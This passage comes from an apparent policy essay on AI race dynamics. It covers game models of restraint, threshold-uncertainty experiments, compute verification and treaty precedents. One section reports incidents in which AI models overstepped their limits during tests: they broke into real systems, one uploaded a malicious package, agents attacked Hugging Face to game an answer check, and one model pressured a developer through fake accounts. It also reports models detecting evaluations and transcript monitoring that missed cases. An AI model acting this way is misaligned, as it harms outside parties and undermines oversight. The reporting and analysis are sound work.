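A gap between the states changes this. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause even if its rival races, but the rival does best to race even if the leader pauses. A lead can therefore make the leader more cautious, as supporters of staying ahead hope, while making its rival more reckless.

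A "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium, because a pausing state can still finish first. The result therefore shows only that a state can benefit from caution, not that it would benefit from stopping.

### Racing over time

Real developers can speed up or slow down in response to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, so caution by the lagging firm does not reduce the danger.

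Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each gains an extra 10 points of profit growth a year from its own progress and loses 5 to its rival's, for a net gain of 5. The firms therefore can't sustain a safe pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone. Above 10%, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. If safety research moves at 80% of top speed, the two limits fall to 2% and 4%, so funding it makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

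Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If outsiders don't see internal models for six months, a firm that cheats in this example can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. When the risk is in the middle range, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the delay, and companies therefore have a selfish reason to admit them.

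This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners. In their model, however, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. When a team can see a rival speed up and respond, that deters the rival from speeding up.

Even then, more openness can undermine restraint. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, so each firm would like the other to stop first. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop, and at intermediate levels of trust this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still.

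### More than two players

Restraint requires more trust in a larger group than in a two-player game. Suppose there are five developers, the risk is 20%, and a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for the rest. Each developer must then be at least 44% sure that all four others will hold back before it does so itself. If it thinks each of them has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is only 41%, so it races. With ten developers, it would have to be about 91% sure of each.

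*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Mergers could help in that case, but they would also concentrate power over AI.

The number of developers matters less if everyone can see who has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, rational firms that observe one another perfectly will stop by a definite point, however many there are. The last firm still racing would want to stop there, the firm before it can count on the last one stopping, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

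### Private estimates of the risk

The game gives both sides the same p, but governments have their own estimates. Suppose a worried government puts the risk at 20% and a sceptical one at 5%. The sceptical government will race whatever its rival does. The worried government, if it knows this, will race too, because racing is the best reply to racing.

Two governments that both worry about the danger can still start a race if each believes the other is sceptical and therefore expects a race. Abraham and colleagues stress that both countries need to share an assessment of the danger and know that they share it.

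In a larger group, the most optimistic member can decide the outcome. If five developers put the risk at 4%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the average is about 15%, well above the level at which restraint starts to pay. But the developer at 4% will race, and the other four will then do best to race too. Better safety engineering at the other four would not fix this, because the weakest link is one developer's belief about the risk.

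*Racing to Ruin* considers the related worry that a rival may be reckless enough never to stop. When trust is low, even rational firms are certain to race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Between those levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects.

### Companies that can only lose what they own

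A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they could pay. Suppose that a catastrophe in the game bankrupts a company, so its payoff is 0 instead of −6. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p), which is more than 3 if p is below 25%.

| Chance of catastrophe | A state that loses 6 | A company that loses only its business |
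|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Races | Races |
| 10% to 25% | Restrains if it trusts its rival enough | Races |
| Above 25% | Restrains if it trusts its rival enough | Restrains if it trusts its rival enough |

Between 10% and 25%, a government and its own companies face different strategic games. Even at 30%, a company would need to be 78% sure that its rival would hold back, while the state would need to be 26% sure. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms as losing only their profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society as well.

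This may be too harsh on executives, who would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and Askell and colleagues regard a company driven only by profit as a worst case. But where profit does determine a company's decisions, a penalty that takes effect before any accident, such as a blocked release, will do more to encourage restraint than the threat of a lawsuit afterwards.

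## Whether the danger can be defined and compliance checked

Rivals who fear the same catastrophe may still race if they disagree about how close it is, or if neither can tell what the other is doing. An agreement to hold back therefore requires that both sides can tell where the danger begins and can observe each other's conduct. Laboratory games give some evidence on how precisely people must know where a danger begins before they will pay to avoid it.

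### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40 and ten rounds in which to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost the rest with a probability they knew in advance.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Money left after paying €20 and succeeding | Expected money after paying nothing and failing | Groups that succeeded |
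|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player does better to keep the money when the risk is 10%. When the risk is 90%, success is worth five times as much as failure, but half the groups still failed. The players could see each other's payments but could not talk.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, everyone proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but nobody had to keep the pledge. In three versions, the students did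 not know the threshold, the size of the loss or both, and a spinning wheel set the missing values after they had paid.

| What the students did not know | Threshold | Loss for each | Average chips bought | Groups that averted the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
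| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of the 20 groups reached it, and each of the other two failed because one member gave far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, only four of the 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of reaching it, and the best of them had a 20% chance.

### Why a blurred line does more harm than an uncertain loss

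Suppose the threshold is 150 and a group has bought 149 chips. The last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves the buyer €15. Buying it is worthwhile whether the loss is €10 or €20, because either is far more than €1.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Each chip also pays every member €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten members together get €2, so they would all be better off if everyone bought the full 20 chips. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns the game from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

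How narrow does the range have to be? If it is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, so an expensive chip is worth buying if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means R can be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that dividing line.

| Threshold | What one more chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avert the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
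|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Twenty chips of uncertainty was enough to stop every group. Science that halves the uncertainty may therefore change nothing if the range is still too wide, but a small reduction near the dividing line could change a great deal.

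People who agree that a catastrophe would be enormous can tolerate a much vaguer idea of where it begins. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula would put the tolerable range at about 158 chips. Groups with an uncertain threshold also cooperate more than groups with no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

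### From students to states

These results are a poor basis for predicting a treaty's chances. The students played for a few euros, mostly among strangers, and had no inspectors or penalties. They also started with equal wealth. In later versions of Milinski's game, unequal starting sums disrupted cooperation, and the successful groups were those that evened out the inequality.

AI differs from the game in ways that make cooperation harder. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, while AI researchers have no agreed range. The students' poker chips were added together, so generous players could partly make up for a stingy one, but four careful AI developers cannot make up for a careless fifth. A state that races may also gain at its rivals' expense, whereas a student who bought nothing took nothing from the others.

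Governments have tools that the students lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where nature's threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to create their own penalties. But governments face the same incentive as the students, who all wanted to avoid a disaster and had talked about how to do it, yet still did far too little when each contribution changed the odds only slightly.

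### Three places to draw the line

For AI, people have proposed drawing the line at the amount of computing used in training, at what a model can do in tests, or at how far AI has taken over the work of improving AI.

| Candidate | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic that went into a model | Better algorithms, and extra computing after training |
| Tested abilities | What a model does when examined | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or the model conceals |
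| Automation of AI research | How much AI speeds up the making of better AI | Dangers from models that already exist |

**Training compute** is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows the figure before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law counts a model as frontier above 10²⁶, ten times as many. Both limits are legislators' choices rather than known points at which models become dangerous. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models within any fixed limit each year, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such algorithms.

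**Tested abilities** are closer to what people fear, since a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous however little computing it took. But tests become less informative as models improve. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to show much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than anyone realises.

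**Automation of AI research** worries Amodei most, because a model that speeds up the building of its successor could carry developers past the other two lines before anyone had time to react. It is also the hardest of the three to measure. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of its report and thought it plausible that the speed-up had passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

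METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main statistical analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions that fitted the data about as well gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff felt twelve times faster at their own work, but working faster doesn't necessarily improve models at the same rate, because quick experiments can still fail.

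It is also unclear how much of the increase came from AI. METR's subjective estimate for October was about 80%. Earlier, Anthropic had stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagreed.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but METR could not be certain even after seeing the private data. The students in Magdeburg knew how many chips they had bought, whereas with AI, people are unsure both where the threshold is and how close they are to it.

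### How far experts agree

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but that the relevant abilities were improving. They also warned that models were getting better at telling a test from real use. They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, with some finding it implausible and others likely.

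Governments do not need to agree on one estimate of the risk. In the payoff table of the previous section, racing alone stopped being worthwhile at a 10% risk, so one government that puts the risk at 15% and another that puts it at 40% could both gain from restraint. However, expert estimates fall on both sides of any such threshold, so a government can find respectable scientists to support its position whether it prefers to race or is worried about the risk. The experts also wrote before the events of the summer.

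### Models that broke out of their tests

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

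In OpenAI's incident, about 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation, published by METR, in which three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises analysing about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers, but OpenAI never ran that check. If monitors that read the models' written reasoning had been running during the tests, they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

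These incidents made part of the danger concrete. Capable models attacked real companies, apparently just to do well on a test, and their developers failed to contain them. Before this, a sceptic could reply that models misbehaved only in artificial situations that researchers had built to provoke them. Detection was also poor. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January, which it found in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

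The evidence does not show that any model was seeking power for itself, and none of these break-ins came near a national catastrophe. People also drew different lessons from the same transcripts. According to a list of complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked back the letter. Better network settings are the remedy if the mistake was mainly there, but if it was in the model, the same model may do something similar wherever it has access to a computer.

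A separate case shows how hard it is to tell whether such a problem has gone away. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

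OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents, so the danger was concrete enough to change what individual companies did. But the incidents did not show governments where to set a limit. Governments can infer from a break-in that models can do serious harm, and perhaps that the threshold is nearer than they had thought, but not how near it is.

### Can anyone show that a model is safe enough?

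Anthropic's 186-page August risk report is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that a company's models are safe enough to keep using. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and concluded that they were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

Three METR researchers tested that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",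 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A safety argument based on a model's weakness stops holding as models improve, and it gives no evidence of how a stronger model will behave. On METR's reading, Anthropic's argument is not yet the convincing safety case that the Venice signatories wanted. In May, METR (2026) had similarly thought that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support a different conclusion, about automated research.

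*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety. Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore argues that outsiders should produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that competitors can copy what works, independent scientists can join the debate, and everyone can judge how good the evaluators are.

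Commercial secrecy limits publication, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, in which case publishing some of the evidence for a slowdown would also help developers speed up.

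The problem is worse for agreements between countries. An American reader may be willing to trust METR's account of what was redacted, but a Chinese official has little reason to, just as an American official would not take the word of an institute in Beijing. Within the United States, a common assessment already looks feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

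### What inspectors could count

Checking whether a developer has kept a promise can be easier than checking whether its model is safe. For example, an inspector can count the chips used to train a model without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

| What to check | What an inspector could learn | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Who bought how many, from the few companies that make them | Smuggle them, or rent chips in another country |
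| Data centres | Where they are, how large, and how much power they draw | Split the work among several ordinary-looking sites |
| Training runs | How much computing a model took, from records of the run | Falsify the records or leave a run out |
| Work inside a company | What staff use AI for, and when they began using a new model | Move the project to a site without evaluators |

Embedded evaluators can already establish some useful facts. At Anthropic, METR learned the dates when unreleased models became available to most employees, which anyone enforcing a waiting period would need to know. But METR relied on records and interviews and did not use the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

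Inspectors who count chips can estimate how quickly a site could finish a forbidden training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take 16 such chips about five years, 1,000 chips about a month and 10,000 chips about three days. A cluster small enough to hide in a basement is therefore of little use today, while a large data centre could finish a forbidden run between monthly inspections. If the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months by 2028.

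During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite because silos are large, fixed, slow to build and used for only one purpose. Data centres have many uses, and satellite images cannot show whether one is training a forbidden model or answering questions with a permitted one. Trained models are also much easier to copy than missiles because they are sets of files, so a government that agreed to destroy one could keep a copy on a few disks.

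On-site inspectors who read an AI company's training records may learn how to train a better model. Arms inspections rarely carried this risk to the same degree, because counting missiles reveals little about how to build them. The Venice group therefore wanted research into ways of confirming a developer's claims without seeing its secrets.

The comparison has limits. The largest AI data centres draw as much electricity as a city, and very few companies can make the chips inside them, so other governments would probably notice if China or the United States tried to build one in secret. Hiding a forbidden training run inside a known facility would be much easier.

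### Warning signs and brakes

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping an agreement is the better choice. If a secret training run is worth 10 to a government and the penalty for getting caught is 30, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above a third. Three independent checks, each with only a 20% chance of catching the run, would together catch it 49% of the time, so a few mediocre methods might be enough. Securing a large enough penalty is harder, because few countries could impose one on the United States or China.

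Wagman's plan does not require the two governments to share values or to agree on how fast AI should advance. They would agree in advance on a list of warning signs:

- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Dangerous biological or cyber abilities rise sharply.
- A developer's use of computing jumps in a way that suggests aggressive scaling.
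- Developers change their methods so that people can see much less of what autonomous systems are doing.

If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps before reaching it. The existing US-China incident channel, by contrast, is for use after something has gone wrong.

This plan is attractive because two governments could agree on a precise limit for automation even though nobody knows how much is too much. In the Magdeburg games, though, a precise threshold worked because crossing it automatically cost every player €15. Crossing a negotiated limit carries no penalty unless someone imposes one, so the agreed signs would make a breach easier to recognize but would not reduce the temptation to commit it.

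The signs also differ in who can see them. Outsiders might notice a jump in computing from chip sales and electricity use, but the other four are visible mainly inside the company. Wagman notes that embedded evaluators could supply part of what is needed, but they solve the problem within a laboratory, not between rival states. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings in climate science may fail, raise false alarms, or arrive when there is little time left to act, and the same caution applies here.

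Measurement error could also bring back the uncertainty that the agreed line was meant to remove. Suppose the United States and China had agreed that developers must pause once AI doubled the speed of research at any of them. METR's November assessment gave a main estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, with plausible values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the two governments could have argued for months about whether developers had to pause. A trigger of 1.3 would have left much less to argue about, but developers would have had to pause earlier, perhaps well before it was necessary.

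## What the ozone, nuclear test and climate agreements show

Governments have agreed on precise limits without knowing exactly how bad a danger was. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) notes that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argues that it must now do the same for AI. The 1987 ozone treaty has nearly eliminated the chemicals it first covered, but the 1963 nuclear test ban ended most fallout without ending testing, and the climate agreements have so far failed to stop emissions from rising.

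### From "appropriate measures" to eight chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how quickly Americans responded. Skin cancer was easy to picture and giving up aerosol sprays was a small sacrifice, so shoppers cut their demand for the sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most of them.

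International action took longer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" to protect people from damage to the ozone layer, but almost any measure would have met that promise. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was far more specific. It named five CFCs and three halons (used in fire extinguishers) and based each country's limits on its 1986 use. Richer countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1989, then cut it by 20% in 1993 and by half in 1998.

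*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 therefore consumed 90. Officials could calculate this from factory and customs records without inspecting the products that used the chemicals. The treaty also weighted each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of the most damaging halon counted as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs.

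### Why the United States would have acted alone

Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to support deep cuts, and a cost-benefit study by the president's economists helped settle the matter. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a White House memo written four months before the treaty, put the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut at $1,328 billion and the costs at no more than $13 billion. The benefits came from preventing about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer. Moore assumed that people would not protect themselves, for example by spending less time in the sun. But even if such precautions had prevented nine-tenths of those deaths, the benefits would still have been ten times the costs.

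The EPA's estimates for the full treaty, which Sunstein reproduces, compare acting alone with acting together. The money is in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

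By the EPA's figures, the United States would have got back about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country had acted. That made it the large member of what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member benefits enough to provide the good alone. Nobody knew how much CFC the ozone layer could take, but this kind of uncertainty, which made cooperation fail in the Magdeburg games, mattered much less here because each American cut paid for itself.

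If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone, since almost as much would have disappeared by 2100 as with no controls. Compared with acting alone, the Montreal Protocol added $2,202 billion in benefits at no extra cost to Americans. These figures rest on contestable assumptions about the distant future, but they don't have to be exact to show that the treaty was worth more than unilateral action. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) put the cost of the strictest option it considered at $24 billion to $65 billion, against $3.5 trillion in benefits from avoided cancers.

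Sunstein concludes that perceived national interest explains the ozone treaty better than concern for the planet does. The record of Britain and the United States supports this. Britain, home to the CFC exporter Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted limits on CFCs and later championed limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. In a comment on Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down differences between ozone loss and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials believed the cost-benefit estimates, but it leaves open whether they were right to reject a climate treaty because of them.

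### Producers, outsiders and poorer countries

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told the Senate in the 1970s that the link with ozone was "purely speculative". By 1986 it supported an international freeze. The company had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American firms expected to do well in the market for replacements. Europeans suspected that the Americans had already secretly developed substitutes.

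Some substitutes for CFCs did not exist yet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the head of an American industry group said in December 1987 that some uses had no suitable alternative, and predicted that the new rules would double the price of CFCs and cost the industry $5.5 billion by 2010. The group still supported the rules, provided that other countries took part. A limit that fell on a fixed timetable gave companies a reason to develop the missing substitutes. As the Federal Trade Commission noted, the EPA also made enforcement simpler by regulating CFC producers instead of users, so it did not have to police every repair shop.

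DuPont worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty. The protocol addressed this by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members, which also gave those countries a reason to join. The penalty for staying out grows with membership, and members don't have to decide each time whether to impose it. Suppose a country in the ten-country example gains 7 by staying out but loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It will stay out if four others have joined, but join if nine have.

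India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of its CFCs. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, an early form of the differentiated duties that some now propose for AI. The articles listed in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) include technical assistance for these countries but no dedicated fund. Members created a fund in 1990, and Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

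Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95% by the time Sunstein wrote. According to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

### Fallout in the milk

Governments tested nuclear weapons in deserts and on remote islands, out of most people's sight. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. UNC's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* explains that rain carried fallout from Nevada onto pastures near St. Louis, and cows' milk carried the strontium-90 into children's bones and teeth.

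In the late 1950s a citizens' committee in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, with help from churches and Scout troops, according to Washington University in St. Louis. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961) reported on 20,439 teeth and found that teeth and bones take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so a lost tooth could show how much strontium was in a living child's bones. Taking part in the research gave parents a personal reason to care about the result.

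Later accounts sometimes give the survey too much credit. The Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably contributed to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests, which it dates to 1959, but the halt began in late 1958, before the survey had results. The best-known finding, a fiftyfold rise in strontium between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, cannot have influenced the treaty signed in August 1963, because the younger children had not yet lost any teeth. But the physician Eric Reiss did present some of the survey's earlier results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

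The survey was also part of a much larger protest. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Linus Pauling took a petition from more than 9,000 scientists to the United Nations in 1958, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women stopped work for a day to protest against testing. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave such campaigners much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty. The campaigners made it politically harder to continue testing, but they had wanted to end all tests.

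### Why the tests went underground

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not agree on how to verify a complete test ban. An explosion in the atmosphere released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far away, so each country could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. An underground test released little debris, and the instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets suspected that inspectors would spy and offered two or three.

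In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Studies in several countries found that strontium in children's teeth then fell sharply, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, and the three signatories moved their tests underground, where about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place.

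The treaty removed the harm that voters noticed most, and probably much of the pressure for a complete ban. Governments gave up the tests that rivals could easily detect and that their weapons designers could do without. They did not sign a ban on underground tests until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

### Kyoto and Paris

In 1988 the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind". Four years later governments promised in a framework convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but the United States kept numerical limits out of the text. The climate negotiations thus started much as the ozone ones had, but they went differently afterward because fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and replacing them looked far more expensive than replacing CFCs.

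The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required richer countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average by 2008–2012, but set no targets for China or India. Sunstein reports that influential studies of the time suggested the United States would lose from the treaty even if every member complied, although other economists estimated much larger benefits from action. The Senate had already voted 95–0 against a treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

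Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions target by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period as a penalty. But a country could escape the penalty by leaving the protocol, and members did not have to stop trading with a country that left. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each set its own target. Members must submit a plan and update it every five years, but they face no penalty for missing their targets. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1997.

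The Paris Agreement may still have helped, because regular reporting makes it harder for governments to ignore the problem. Cheaper technology has probably helped more. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, so many countries now build solar plants to save money. Climate policy has worked best where countries gained a cheap substitute, as they did in the ozone case, and worst where a country must accept a loss for a benefit it shares with about 190 others.

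### The five questions for each agreement

| | Montreal, 1987 | Test ban, 1963 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is the good?* | An intact ozone layer | Air and food without new fallout | A stable climate | A stable climate |
| *Who supplies it?* | Richer countries first, then all | Countries that test bombs | Richer countries | Every country |
| *What is the first act?* | Freeze the use of named CFCs | Stop tests above ground | Meet a national target | Submit a plan |
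| *How would anyone see a breach?* | Production and trade records | Debris and satellites | National emissions reports | National progress reports |
| *What does a defector lose?* | Trade in the chemicals | Its rivals' restraint | Little, if it leaves | Some reputation |

The Montreal Protocol does well on all five questions. The first act that the Kyoto Protocol required was almost as precise, but the United States saw no gain in it and lost little by refusing. A common interest therefore needs more than precise wording to be politically actionable.

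### Where AI differs

AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies make the dangerous product and governments could regulate them directly. But DuPont could replace CFCs with refrigerants that did far less damage to the ozone layer. An AI model's usefulness is much harder to separate from its danger, because the skill that lets it repair software also lets it attack software. Specialised systems, such as those that design proteins, could replace general models for some purposes, but there is no agreement that they would be enough, and a government that wants superintelligence for strategic advantage is unlikely to accept them as a substitute.

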